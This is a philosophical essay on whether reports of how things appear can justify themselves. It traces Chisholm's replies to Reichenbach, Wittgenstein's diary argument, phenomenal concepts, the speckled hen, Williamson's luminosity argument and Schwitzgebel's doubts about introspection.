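When the owner of the clock considers how its face appears to her, she may say that it appears white. She learned the word "white" from snow, milk and paper, long before she saw this clock. If using the word means saying that the clock looks like those things, her report is partly about the past, and someone can ask what justifies her in thinking she remembers them correctly. The report would then need support from memory, so it would not end the series of questions. Chisholm considered this the most convincing argument against his view that such reports justify themselves. He took it from Reichenbach, whose theory of probability had also given him his example of an endless series of reasons.

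### Reichenbach's objection

Reichenbach's example is the statement "There is a flash of lightning", which may be false because the beam of a lighthouse or a blow to the eye can produce the same impression. A cautious speaker can say instead that there is a flash of lightning, or something that looks like one, or only an impression of that kind. Each added alternative makes the statement more likely to be true. But he still specifies the impression with the words "flash of lightning", which refer to something he has seen before and called by that name, whether or not it was really lightning. The statement therefore depends on memory, because it makes what Reichenbach calls a "comparison between a present object and a formerly seen object".

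Reichenbach thought that the statement would have no content if the speaker dropped the comparison. The speaker would only be attaching a label, such as a number, to what he sees. Calling an experience "17" gives no information, even to the speaker, unless he also calls other experiences "17", and to do that he has to compare them.

Reichenbach also considered keeping the comparison within the present. Yesterday's flash is gone, so the speaker has only a memory image of it to compare with today's. He could limit his claim to saying that what he sees now resembles the image he has now, which would be true even if the image misrepresented yesterday's flash. Reichenbach replied that stating anything takes time, during which the experience or the image might change, so the speaker can only approach certainty. Chisholm does not need certainty, but he still faces a difficulty because the speaker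 describes what he sees by its likeness to the image without saying what the image is like.

### Three uses of "appears"

Chisholm replies by distinguishing several uses of "appears", as he had already done in his book *Perceiving* (1957).

| Use | What "The wall appears white" then means | Can it end the questions? |
|---|---|---|
| To hedge a belief | I am inclined to believe that the wall is white | Yes, but only as a report of what I am inclined to believe |
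| To compare | The wall appears the way white things normally appear | No, because I need grounds for saying how white things normally appear |
| To describe without comparing | The wall appears to me in a certain way, which I call "white" | Yes, according to Chisholm |

Reichenbach in effect denies that "appears white" has a noncomparative use. Chisholm argues that the comparative use presupposes one. "Appears white" can be short for "appears the way white things normally appear". But we can also explain a white thing as a thing with the colour of things that ordinarily appear white. If "appears white" were comparative there too, a white thing would be a thing with the colour of things that ordinarily appear the way white things normally appear. That explanation is useless because it relies on the notion of a white thing to explain what a white thing is. Chisholm concludes that when we explain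 "white thing" this way, "appears white" must describe the way of appearing itself.

Chisholm makes the same point with the sentence "White things normally appear white". The sentence seems informative, since it would be false if the only light in the world were red. Read comparatively, it would mean that white things normally appear the way white things normally appear, which would be true whatever they looked like.

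This argument proves less than Chisholm needs. The sentence "White things normally appear the way this sheet of paper appears to me now" is also informative, even though it makes a comparison. So the argument shows that "appears white" does not always mean "appears the way white things normally appear", but it does not show that we ever use the phrase without making any comparison.

Chisholm's 1977 account of the comparative use, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives him a better argument. On this account, to say that something appears blue is to say that it now appears in a certain way and that blue things may normally be expected to appear in that way. Only the second claim requires memory. The first is about the present alone, and the comparison could not be true without it, because two things cannot look alike unless each of them looks some way. So there are ways of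 appearing to compare, but this does not yet show that anyone can think about a way of appearing without making the comparison.

### What can be thought and what can be communicated

Chisholm agrees with Reichenbach that if I want you to know how something appears to me, I have to relate its appearance to something familiar to you. Max Black had argued that philosophers could protect statements about sense experience from all correction only by making them useless for communication. Chisholm accepts that this may be so, but he is asking whether *I* can attribute anything to the way a thing now appears to me without comparing it with something else. The answer could be yes even if I could never tell you what I had attributed.

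Chisholm thinks that philosophers who deny that an experience can be described without comparing it with others are relying on a general theory, common to American pragmatism and idealism, that to think about a thing is to relate it to other things. In his 1929 book, Lewis says that we grasp a present experience only to the extent that we relate it to future experience, while Blanshard says that we grasp it only to the extent that we can include it in a single intelligible system. If they were right, the problem would extend beyond appearances. "I hope that the peace will continue" would also relate my hope to something else, and no statement would justify itself.

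Chisholm objects that this theory seems to imply that nobody knows anything. Blanshard admitted that his version led to some scepticism about present knowledge. A. O. Lovejoy reportedly said that, for Dewey, the closest we ever get to "I know" is "I am about to have known". But a sceptic would not count this consequence against the theory. Chisholm also derives it partly from his own view that justification needs self-justifying statements, the very view under attack.

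Chisholm also has a more direct argument. Suppose that thinking about one thing always involves thinking about a second. If thinking about the second always involves thinking about a third, and so on, no thought could ever be complete. If it does not, I can think about two things as related without bringing in anything else, and he asks why I should not be able to think about one thing, as having a certain property, in the same way.

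This is a good reply to the claim that all thought is comparison, but Reichenbach needs only the claim that using words like "white" involves comparison. "Anna is tall" compares Anna with other people, even though it mentions only her. Perhaps "The clock appears white" likewise compares the clock with other things.

An experience can arguably be described without comparing it with others. Calling Anna tall compares her with other people, because she would not have been tall if everyone else had been a foot taller. But if every other white thing the clock's owner had ever seen had looked green to her, the clock could still appear to her exactly as it does now, although she would probably have a different word for how it looks.

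### Apples and potatoes

Chisholm presents another objection as an argument between two people. The first says that something in front of him just does appear white, and that this is the end of the matter. The second replies that the first is assuming he uses the word "white" as he used it before, or as other people use it, and that to justify this assumption he would have to mention other people and other occasions. The second concludes that "This appears white" is therefore a statement about those people and occasions too, and not only about the speaker's present experience.

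Chisholm answers that the conclusion does not follow, because what a man means to say differs from his assumption that he is using the right words to say it. He may need evidence about English usage to justify that assumption, but this evidence need not be part of the justification for what he means to say.

A Frenchman unsure of his English says "There are apples in the basket", meaning that there are potatoes in it. (The French for "potato" is *pomme de terre*, literally "apple of the earth".) Showing him that he has used the wrong word gives him no reason to doubt his belief that there are potatoes in the basket. A reprint of the essay has "apples" in this last clause too, but the example makes sense only if the belief is about potatoes. The reprint seems to contain a similar slip in a note on Black, where it has "do affect" for the bearing of his points on the question, although Chisholm's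 argument requires that they do not affect it.

The example refutes the critic's inference, because someone who wrongly calls an appearance "white" may be right about the appearance and wrong only about English. But the Frenchman has a thought about potatoes, which he could express correctly in French and check by looking in the basket. Chisholm assumes that the man who says "This appears white" also has a thought about the appearance that does not depend on his choice of words. Reichenbach would ask what that thought is if it is not a comparison.

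### From "Something appears white" to "I sense whitely"

Chisholm tried to find a sentence that expressed this thought and nothing else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the steps:

- "Something appears white to me" mentions a thing that appears, and in a hallucination there may be none.
- "I have a white appearance" avoids mentioning a physical thing, but it uses a noun, "appearance", which suggests that I am related to a mental object.
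- "I am appeared white to" removes the noun. But "white" is still an adjective, and an adjective normally describes some thing.
- "I am appeared whitely to", or "I sense whitely", turns the adjective into an adverb, which says *how* I sense.

Philosophers call this the adverbial theory of experience. Its main rival at the time was the sense-datum theory, which holds that people are directly aware of objects called sense-data in experience. When red light falls on a white wall, a sense-datum theorist says that the person looking at it is aware of something that really is red. Since the wall is white, the red thing must be a sense-datum. On Chisholm's account, nothing in the situation has to be red. The person senses redly, and "redly" describes how she senses, much as "slowly" describes how someone walks.

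Chisholm used the new wording "I sense greenly" partly to avoid assuming more kinds of object than necessary, but he also needed it for his argument about the regress. If someone who hallucinates a green table reports that a green sense-datum is appearing to her, we can reasonably ask what justifies her in thinking that sense-data exist. She would need a philosophical theory to answer, and that theory would need justification too. If she reports only that she senses greenly, she does not commit herself to such a theory.

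*The logic of appearing* (1967) argues that we cannot get rid of appearances so easily. When I say that one bath feels warmer to me than another, I mean that its *feel* is warmer than the other's, not that the bath has more of a complicated property called "feeling warm". According to the paper, this commits me to the existence of feels. An adverbialist can reply that adverbs allow comparisons too. If Anna sings more loudly than Ben, her singing is louder than his, which commits us to two acts of singing but not to an object that each of them sings to. In the same way, we can compare two episodes of feeling without supposing that either is directed at an inner object.

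Frank Jackson raised a harder problem in the 1970s. Someone who sees a red square beside a green circle senses redly, squarely, greenly and circularly. So does someone who sees a green square beside a red circle, but their experiences differ. Sense-datum theorists can easily explain the difference, because they hold that the first person is aware of an object that is both red and square and the second is not. Adverbialists can introduce a single adverb, "red-squarely", but they then have to explain why anyone who senses red-squarely also senses redly. This is a serious objection to adverbialism as a full account of what experience is like, but it matters less for Chisholm's simplest examples, in which a person reports a single colour or taste.

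Rewording "This appears white" as "I sense whitely" does not answer Reichenbach's objection. If the new word "whitely" means "in the way white things usually make people sense", the second sentence is as much a comparison as the first. Chisholm stipulates that he is using "whitely" without comparing, but this works only if the word has a meaning that involves no comparison.

### The 1952 symposium

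Reichenbach had debated the same issue with Lewis and Goodman at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association at Bryn Mawr College in December 1951, and they published their three papers together as *The Experiential Element in Knowledge* (Reichenbach, Goodman and Lewis 1952). In *Probability without certainty*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) distinguish three matters in the long dispute between Lewis and Reichenbach: whether there are basic beliefs, what they are like, and how beliefs support one another. Their calculation about the bacteria concerns the last of these. The symposium was also about what basic beliefs are like, especially whether reports of present experience are certain.

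Lewis argued that people must be able to recognise an experience while they are having it, because science depends on this. Gift (1960), in *Sense, Certainty and Signaling*, explains his reasoning with the example of a flight of granite steps. For Lewis, the claim that the steps are there implies predictions that experience can settle. One of them is roughly that if I seem to be walking towards what looks like a flight of steps, each step will appear to grow larger. To test this, I have to recognise that appearance when it comes. If I could not recognise my experiences as I had them, I could not test any prediction, and experience would have no bearing on science. Lewis allowed that people can give an experience the wrong label but denied that they can fail to identify it, which is close to Chisholm's distinction between the Frenchman's word and his belief.

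Lewis's argument shows that we must usually be able to recognise our experiences, but it does not show that we can never be wrong about them. A thermometer that occasionally gives a false reading is still useful for testing predictions about the temperature.

Reichenbach and Goodman both pointed out that reports of experience have to be consistent with a person's other beliefs, and Reichenbach added that wishful thinking can distort them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman* contrasts Lewis's view with Goodman's. For Lewis, if I learn that the plane I saw was really Superman, I have to withdraw my claim about the plane, but nothing could make me withdraw my claim that there were a blue spot and a red spot in the middle of my visual field. Goodman thought that new evidence could make me revise even that. For example, I may judge that a spot is blue, then a moment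 later that it is violet, and also that it has not changed. These cannot all be true, so I have to give up at least one.

Gift explains that Goodman also accused Lewis of confusing what makes statements of immediate experience true with what makes them credible. Goodman proposed to explain their truth in terms of signals. Suppose someone predicts at noon that there will be a red patch in the visual field at one o'clock, and someone says at one o'clock, "There is now a red patch in the visual field." The later statement is true if and only if the prediction is true, and the prediction is true if it is a genuine signal of the patch. Lewis complained that later confirmation gives no grounds for a statement in the present. Gift replies that the theory of signals is about truth, and that Goodman took up justification in a later book, *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. This is a fair defence, but it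 means that the theory of signals does not explain what justifies the person who sees the red patch in saying that it is there.

Goodman's case against certainty is convincing, and Chisholm can accept it, since he does not claim that mistakes about appearances are impossible. If I later judge that the spot is violet, I may have a reason to withdraw my judgement that it was blue, but it does not follow that I needed some other reason to make the earlier judgement. Reichenbach's argument, however, is about support, so granting that reports are fallible does not answer it.

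### Wittgenstein's diary

Reichenbach said that a label for a single experience would be useless. Wittgenstein argued in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that it would not even have a meaning. He imagines a man who keeps a diary of a certain sensation. The man concentrates on the sensation and writes "S", intending to write "S" again whenever it comes back. "S" is supposed to belong to a private language, which nobody else could understand because its words refer to things that only the speaker can know about.

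Wittgenstein asks what it would be for the man to use "S" correctly the next time. The man has only his impression that this is the same sensation again, and nothing independent to check it against. He cannot appeal to his memory of the first sensation, because his memory is part of what he needs to check. Wittgenstein compares such an appeal to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. He concludes that if whatever seems right to the man is right, then "here we can't talk about 'right'". Some readers take his point to be that memory is too unreliable to give "S" a meaning. On the more common reading, the problem is that nothing has ever determined what would count as remembering correctly.

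Wittgenstein's argument does not apply to every report of an experience. The owner of the clock learned "white" from other people, who corrected her when she used it for cream or grey. They would notice if she began to say that coal appeared white as well as snow. Wittgenstein denied that people could give words for sensations their meaning by private attention alone. He did not deny that people have sensations or can talk about them.

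Chisholm is more open to criticism than this suggests, because he separates the non-comparative use of "white" from everything that makes the word public. Suppose that snow had always appeared to me the way coal appears to you, and coal the way snow appears to you. We might both call snow "white" and never notice a difference. The comparative sentence "Snow appears the way white things normally appear" would be true for both of us. But if "white" names a way of appearing, we would mean different things by "Snow appears white", and neither of us could find this out. Chisholm accepts something very like this possibility when he admits that I can tell you how things appear to me only by making comparisons.

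Chisholm's best defence against Wittgenstein's private language argument is that he is talking about thought, whereas the argument is about language. This defence is incomplete, because thoughts can be incorrect too. If I judge that this experience is of the same kind as an earlier one, something must make the judgement right or wrong. Chisholm can say that the experiences themselves do this, since they are either alike or not, whether or not anyone can check. Wittgenstein's followers will reply that any two experiences are alike in some respects and different in others, and that the man in his example, who records a sensation in a diary, has not determined which respects count. This is a good reply if the man has only attended to a sensation once, but it is weaker against someone with a settled ability to sort colours, because that ability favours some likenesses over others.

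Chisholm also uses Wittgenstein against Reichenbach. In the *Blue Book*, lectures he dictated in the 1930s, Wittgenstein considers the idea that someone told to fetch a red flower must carry a red image in his mind and compare flowers with it. People do sometimes search this way, but usually they just look around and pick one. And if the order were to *imagine* a red patch, nobody would think we first had to imagine another one to use as a pattern. If a person can apply "red" without consulting a sample, applying it does not have to involve comparing something present with something remembered.

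### What Mary can think

Since about 1990, philosophers of mind have discussed non-comparative thoughts about experience as "phenomenal concepts", which are ways of thinking about an experience in terms of what it is like to have it. Many of these discussions begin with a story Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. One day she leaves the room and sees something red.

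Inside the room, Mary could already think about the experience that people have when they look at ripe tomatoes, which is a comparative thought in Chisholm's sense. When she first sees a red wall, she can think of her new experience as being like *this*, and she may wonder whether it is the one people have when they look at tomatoes. She would learn something from the answer. So she seems to have two ways of thinking about the same kind of experience, and only one of them relates it to tomatoes. This supports Chisholm's point about "White things normally appear white", and it is harder to explain away because Mary has not yet compared the wall's appearance with that of any other red thing.

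Brian Loar suggested in 1990 that phenomenal concepts are *recognitional*. He compared them to the ability of someone who comes across an unfamiliar succulent in the California desert. She soon learns to recognise plants of that kind as "another of those", though she has no name for them and could not describe what they have in common. She gained this ability by seeing earlier plants, but she can use it without remembering any of them. Similarly, most people can recognise a neighbour's face without being able to recall a particular occasion on which they saw it.

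This gives Chisholm an answer to Reichenbach. To judge that the clock appears white, its owner needs an ability that she acquired in the past and has retained. If she had lost it, she could not make the judgement. But an ability that a person needs in order to make a judgement is not the same as evidence for that judgement. Someone who adds seven and five has to have retained an understanding of "seven", and yet her reason for answering "twelve" does not include a claim about how she used the word last year. (Sellars argued that a person who makes such a report must also *know* something about how reliable reports like hers are, which would be a further requirement.)

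The charge of emptiness still applies to one kind of phenomenal thought. If Mary thinks only "My experience is like *this*", and "this" refers to whatever experience she is having, her thought cannot be false, but it does not classify the experience. Wittgenstein imagined a similar case, in which someone says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. Mary's thought could stop the regress of justification, but it could not support any other belief, since it would be true whatever she was looking at.

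David Chalmers argued in 2003 that Mary can also form a concept that is partly made up of the quality she is attending to. She would have formed a different concept if she had been looking at something green, so her thought has a definite content even though she doesn't compare the experience with anything else. He held that she cannot be wrong when she applies this concept to the experience, because the experience itself supplies the quality she attributes to it. But at first the concept exists only while she attends to the experience. To use it in thinking about anything else, she must keep some version of it after the experience ends, and she could later misapply that version.

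Some philosophers doubt that there are phenomenal concepts. Derek Ball and Michael Tye both argued in 2009 that Mary could have had the ordinary concept of an experience of red while still in her room. People can share a concept that they only partly understand, as patients do when they talk to their doctors about arthritis, and Mary understood a great deal about red. If Ball and Tye are right, seeing the wall does not give her a new concept. But Chisholm needs only that she can now apply a concept to her experience without relying on evidence about tomatoes, and she can do this even if she had the concept all along.

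A person can wrongly apply any concept that really classifies. The owner of the clock may be able to tell white from green at once and still confuse white with a very pale cream. If the clock's face appears cream to her and she judges that it appears white, her mistake need not be about the English word, so the distinction between the Frenchman's belief and his vocabulary will not explain it.

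## Can someone have an experience and be unable to know it?

The owner of the clock can be wrong about how its face appears to her. Chisholm's 1977 definition allows this because it requires a self-presenting proposition to be evident to her when it is true, but does not rule out false beliefs about the same subject. A counterexample would be a case in which someone has an experience and it is not evident to her that she has it. Because the definition includes the word "necessarily", even one possible case of this kind would show that reports of that sort of experience are not self-presenting. Philosophers have discussed two candidates at length, a speckled hen and a cold morning.

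### The speckled hen

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle posed the problem of the speckled hen to A. J. Ayer. You glance at a speckled hen, and 48 of its speckles are in view. According to the sense-datum theory, which Ayer held, you are then aware of an appearance with 48 speckles. If nobody can be wrong about such appearances, you should be able to say at once how many speckles this one has. You could do that with two or three speckles, but with 48 you would probably get the number wrong.

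Ayer replied in 1940 that the appearance has no definite number of speckles, so there is no number to be wrong about. Chisholm objected in "The Problem of the Speckled Hen" (1942). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his objection as a dilemma. If it is neither true nor false that the appearance has 48 speckles, Ayer has to give up the law that every proposition is either true or false. If the appearance has many speckles but not 48, 47, or any other number, Ayer's claim is like saying that the war will be won in 1943 but not in any month of that year.

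This is convincing if an appearance is a thing with speckles on it, since any collection of speckles has a number. It is less convincing on Chisholm's later view that there are no such things, only ways of sensing. A witness can remember that there were a lot of people at a bus stop without remembering any particular number. If sensing is like remembering in this respect, you could sense "many-speckledly" without sensing "48-speckledly", and Ayer would be right. But suppose the speckles are large, the hen stands still, and you can see every speckle clearly from the start. If you then count 48, it is hard to believe that your experience had no definite number of speckles until you finished.

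Chisholm did not need Ayer's answer, because he accepted that the report "I seem to see 48 speckles" is not part of the foundation of knowledge. He thought that simpler reports justify it, such as those you make as you count. He also pointed out that most of what we see is as complicated as the hen. Only reports of simple features, such as colours, tastes and simple shapes, can be foundational.

### What separates three speckles from 48?

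Chisholm now has to say which features are simple. The encyclopedia contrasts a triangle, which most people recognise at a glance, with a chiliagon, a thousand-sided figure that almost nobody could identify without counting. It proposes that a feature is basic for a person if she needs no evidence beyond having the experience to be justified in believing that her experience has that feature. For most people, having five speckles is basic in this sense, but having 48 is not.

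The test sorts the cases correctly, but it does not explain why an experience of three speckles justifies a belief about their number when an experience of 48 does not. If we answer that three is a basic feature, then by this test we are only repeating that the experience justifies the belief.

Chisholm's 1982 definition of a self-presenting property avoids this circle, because it requires only that anyone who has the property believes he has it when he considers the question. Someone who sees 48 speckles and wonders whether there are 48 may well have no opinion, so sensing 48 speckles is not self-presenting. Looking triangular may not be self-presenting either. According to the encyclopedia, a very young child often cannot match a triangular block to the triangular hole, so looking triangular is a basic feature for adults but not for her. If she can have the experience and wonder about it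 without recognising the shape, then looking triangular does not meet the definition's condition, which has to hold for everyone.

In the early 2000s Ernest Sosa used the speckled hen against newer foundationalists, including Bonjour and Richard Fumerton. Bonjour, who had by then given up coherentism, held that a person can directly compare an experience with her description of it and see that the description fits. Fumerton held that a belief is justified without inference when the person is directly acquainted with the fact, with her thought, and with the correspondence between them. Sosa imagined someone who experiences 48 speckles and believes that there are 48, but only as a guess. She is conscious of the speckles and her description fits them, but her belief is not justified.

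Sosa distinguished two senses of "aware". In one sense, we are aware of everything in our experience, including all 48 speckles. In the other, we are aware only of what we notice. The first kind of awareness is not enough to justify a belief, as the guess shows. Noticing that there are 48 speckles is enough, but it already involves knowing that there are 48, so it can't explain how the belief becomes justified. Sosa's own explanation was that people are reliable about small numbers. Someone could easily be wrong in believing that she sees 48 speckles, but not in believing that she sees three.

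Fumerton replied that the guesser lacks one of the three kinds of acquaintance he requires. She is acquainted with the speckles and with her thought that there are 48, but not with the correspondence between them. His reply gives the right verdict but doesn't explain why a person can be acquainted with the correspondence for three speckles but not for 48.

Richard Feldman gave a more informative answer in 2004. He suggested that most people have a concept of how three speckles look and apply it directly to that look. They have no such concept for 48 speckles, so they have to count. But having a concept of a look seems to involve being able to tell when something looks that way. If so, Feldman's explanation relies on the kind of ability that Sosa thought explained the difference between the two cases.

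Reliability may not be enough either. Suppose a surgeon secretly alters a man's brain so that whenever the man sees exactly 48 speckles, he finds himself believing there are 48. His belief is reliable, but if he has no idea why he is inclined to say "48" and not "50", he seems to be in much the same position as the guesser.

Psychologists have measured the limit of this ability. In an experiment published in 1949, E. L. Kaufman and his colleagues flashed patterns of dots on a screen for a fifth of a second. People made almost no mistakes with up to five or six dots, but had to estimate when there were more. The limit varies with the kind of pattern and the person, and the encyclopedia cites Elijah Chudnoff's 2021 discussion of evidence that training can give people new abilities to recognise things.

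A beginner and a trained musician hear the same two notes, but only the musician recognises the interval as a major third. If training has changed how the notes sound to her, she has an experience that the beginner lacks, and Chisholm can say that this experience makes her belief evident. But the notes may sound the same to both of them, and she may only have learned to classify the sound. In that case, the same experience makes something evident to her but not to the beginner, so what is evident to her depends on her ability as well as her experience. She may not be able to tell just by reflecting how good that ability is.

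### Feeling cold from dawn to noon

The problem of the speckled hen doesn't affect Chisholm's simplest examples, since a person can know that he feels cold without counting anything. But in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that a person can feel cold and be unable to know it. He had published an earlier version of the argument in *Cognitive homelessness* (1996), which opposed the philosophical temptation to believe in a realm where nothing is hidden from us. Descartes thought that each person's own mind was such a realm.

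Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever someone is in it, he is in a position to know that he is. In his example, a man feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning he concentrates on whether he feels cold, so if he is ever in a position to know that he does, he knows it. He cannot notice any change in his feelings from one millisecond to the next. Williamson derives a contradiction from four premises:

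1. If the man feels cold at one moment, he knows at that moment that he feels cold.
2. If he knows at one moment that he feels cold, he still feels cold one millisecond later.
3. He feels cold at dawn.
4. He does not feel cold at noon.

He feels cold at dawn (third premise), so he knows that he feels cold (first premise), so he still feels cold a millisecond later (second premise). If dawn is at six, we can apply these last two steps 21.6 million times and conclude that he feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth premise.

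The last two premises describe the morning, so either the first or the second must be false. The first follows from the assumption that feeling cold is luminous. (The argument works just as well with a longer morning and longer intervals, if one doubts that anyone can make up his mind in a millisecond.) Williamson keeps the second premise and concludes that feeling cold is not luminous. He thinks the same reasoning applies to being in pain, things appearing a certain way, and almost every other condition that a person can gradually enter or leave.

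The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is still a heap. But Williamson's second premise is that a man who *knows* he feels cold at one moment still feels cold at the next. He does not assume this of a man who merely feels cold, and the premise needs its own defence.

### Could the belief stop exactly when the feeling does?

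Williamson's defence is that knowledge has to be safe from error, meaning that a person knows something only if she does not believe it falsely in any very similar case. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013), which defends Williamson, supports this principle with an example. Suppose I look out of the window and correctly believe that it is raining, but a prankster has put a screen there that shows a film of rain. I do not know that it is raining, because I would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped.

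The second premise does not follow immediately from the principle because, as Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained*, the principle excludes only false *beliefs* in similar cases. Suppose the man stops believing that he feels cold at the exact moment he stops feeling cold. Then his belief is true at the last moment he feels cold, and a millisecond later he has no belief that could be false.

Srinivasan replies that we have to consider what could easily have happened as well as what did. People tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who looks at a jar of 1000 marbles and thinks that it contains a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. In the same way, a man who believes at one moment that he feels cold is disposed to believe it a millisecond later, when his feeling is almost the same. Even if he stops believing it exactly when he stops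 feeling cold, he could easily have believed it a moment longer, when it was false. His belief at the last moment of feeling cold is therefore true but not safe.

That is a good argument if a belief about a feeling is distinct from the feeling, as a belief about marbles is distinct from the marbles. Many defenders of luminosity deny that the belief and the feeling are distinct. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, describes a Mr Davis in whom a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and the belief that he feels cold. When the feeling ends, the belief necessarily ends with it, so there is no similar case in which he has the belief without the feeling.

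Weatherson supports this with a point about safety. If Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438, he is right, but he does not know it. We can explain this by saying that his *belief* could easily have been false, even though what he believes could not have been. If he had forgotten to carry a hundred, the part of his brain that holds the belief could have held "338" instead. His feeling of cold passes this test, because that belief could not exist without being true. Mr Davis may also form a separate judgement by examining how he feels, and Weatherson allows that Williamson's argument may well work against such judgements.

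Berker does not think the feeling and the belief have to be identical. It would be enough if a person's belief that he feels cold were always true once he had considered the matter as carefully as he could. Williamson gives no argument against such a connection, and Berker thinks Williamson cannot assume there isn't one, because that is what the dispute is about.

Berker needs a guarantee that someone who believes he feels cold does feel cold, and Chisholm's definitions do not supply it. The 1982 definition guarantees only the converse, that someone who feels cold and considers whether he does must believe it. The definition allows him to keep believing that he feels cold for several minutes after he has stopped. Chisholm could not simply add the missing guarantee, because it would mean that nobody who thinks carefully is ever wrong about such feelings, and he did not want to claim that.

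### Almost believing something false

Goldstein and Waxman (2020) note that readers have found two arguments in Williamson's discussion, one about belief and one about degrees of confidence. He seems to have intended the second to work even if a person's beliefs about whether he feels cold must always match what he feels. Suppose the man's confidence that he feels cold declines slowly, and he stops believing it at the exact moment when it stops being true. A millisecond later, he is still almost as confident as before, although he no longer feels cold. Williamson argues that this confidence is misplaced, and that the man's almost equal confidence a millisecond earlier was therefore not reliable enough for knowledge.

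Berker answers with an imaginary unit of felt cold, the "freezon". The man's feeling falls steadily from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon. His confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, keeps pace with it:

confidence = (freezons + 50) ÷ 100.

To make the example precise, Berker stipulates that the man feels cold if and only if the feeling is above 30 freezons, and believes he feels cold if and only if his confidence is above 0.8.

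| Time | Freezons | Does he feel cold? | Confidence | Does he believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 50 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Last cold moment | Just above 30 | Yes | Just above 0.8 | Yes |
| One millisecond later | 30 or just below | No | 0.8 or just below | No |
| Noon | −50 | No | 0 | No |

By Williamson's standard, the man does not know that he feels cold at the last moment when he does. Berker finds this absurd, because the man's beliefs match his feelings perfectly all morning. To meet the standard, his confidence would have to drop suddenly when he stopped feeling cold, and physical systems hardly ever change like that. We call a warning light reliable if it turns red when a room gets too hot, even though it cannot change colour in an instant.

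Srinivasan does not accept that the man is so reliable. She compares him with Henry, who watches a glass fill with water. Henry's confidence that the glass is at least half full rises in step with the water, so he is already 20 per cent confident when it is only a fifth full, which is poor judgement. A better judge would have almost no confidence until the water was close to the halfway mark. But even a better judge would be nearly convinced just before the water got there, and might act on something false. In another of Srinivasan's examples, Mirra sees a row of real barns and, behind it, a row of fakes. She is 70 per cent confident that the first row consists of barns, which is just enough for belief, and 69 per cent confident about the second. All her beliefs are true, but it would be odd to say that she knows the first row is real.

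Srinivasan's argument is stronger than Berker's. A warning light can be very useful even if it cannot reliably distinguish a temperature just above the limit from one just below it. Her standard also does not lead to the general scepticism Berker fears, because the man still knows that he feels cold for most of the time that he does, and fails to know it only near the end.

Srinivasan admits that the analogy with barns and glasses would not persuade everyone. Some philosophers think that feeling cold just is believing, perhaps after reflection, that one feels cold, so there is no separate feeling for the belief to get right or wrong. Others hold that knowing one's own feelings is "no cognitive achievement" and that the usual requirements for knowledge do not apply to it. Srinivasan replies that philosophers mostly adopted these accounts to save luminosity, so the accounts give it little independent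 support. Chisholm cannot easily use either account. He thinks the feeling justifies the belief, which would make no sense if they were the same thing, and he counts reports of feelings as knowledge under the same definition he uses for everything else.

### Evident but not known

Berker says Chisholm comes closest of any philosopher to explicitly building a theory of knowledge on luminosity. Leaving aside a complication about beliefs that are true by luck, Chisholm held in 1977 that a person knows a proposition if it is true, he accepts it, and it is evident to him. If "I feel cold" is self-presenting, it is evident to the man for as long as he feels cold, so during that time he knows it whenever he accepts it. Williamson's argument is meant to show that he does not know it near the end of that time.

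Chisholm could say that the proposition is still evident at the last cold moment but is no longer known. Berker calls a condition "lustrous" if a person in it is always in a position to believe *with justification* that he is in it. Williamson's argument cannot show that feeling cold isn't lustrous, because justified beliefs don't have to be safe, or even true. To be lustrous, a feeling need only justify the belief while it lasts, whatever happens a millisecond later. Foundationalists who care mainly about justification can therefore accept Williamson's conclusion. Chisholm would have to change his definition of knowledge, but he was trying to stop a regress of justification.

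The argument is a stronger objection to Chisholm's internalism, the assumption that people can find out by reflection whether their beliefs are justified. At the last cold moment, the man's feeling justifies him in believing that he feels cold. One millisecond later he no longer feels cold, so he loses that justification. But he cannot notice any difference between the two moments, however hard he reflects.

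We can also repeat Williamson's argument with "it is evident to him that he feels cold" in place of "he feels cold". This is evident at dawn and not at noon, and it presumably stops being evident as gradually as he warms up. If the argument works for feelings, it also shows that something can be evident to a person who, even while considering the matter, cannot know that it is evident. That conclusion contradicts the principles with which Chisholm replaced the KK thesis. Weatherson's defence of the luminosity of feeling cold does not help Chisholm here, because Weatherson accepts Williamson's argument against the KK thesis. He holds that knowing something (his example is where to buy the best Guinness) is not the sort of state that could be identical with the belief that one is in it.

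Weatherson borrows Chisholm's term "self-presenting" for states like Mr Davis's, but he warns foundationalists not to rely on them. We do know some things, but it is an open question whether human brains work like Mr Davis's. If all knowledge depended on such states, it would be just as open whether we know anything. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks foundations have to be luminous. A foundationalist could instead claim only that feelings make beliefs about them evident in ordinary, clear cases, not in every possible case.

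### Errors about one's own experience

Williamson's man is briefly ignorant of a borderline feeling. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make much larger mistakes, even when they attend carefully to their present experience. In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), he asks readers how much of their visual field is clear. Many people say that most of it is. He then suggests a test, taken from Daniel Dennett, in which a person draws a playing card without looking at it, stares straight ahead, and slowly moves the card in from the side. Most people are surprised at how close to the centre the card has to come before they can tell its suit, or even its colour.

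In another of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He thinks about it sincerely and denies it, but her judgement from his face may be more accurate than his own introspection. He also repeated a questionnaire that a psychologist had given to American students in 1942, when about 71 per cent said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. In 2001 only about 18 per cent of the students he asked said so. He doubts that dreams had changed so much. It is more likely that many people in one period or the other were wrong about their dreams, perhaps because they thought of them as like the films of their time.

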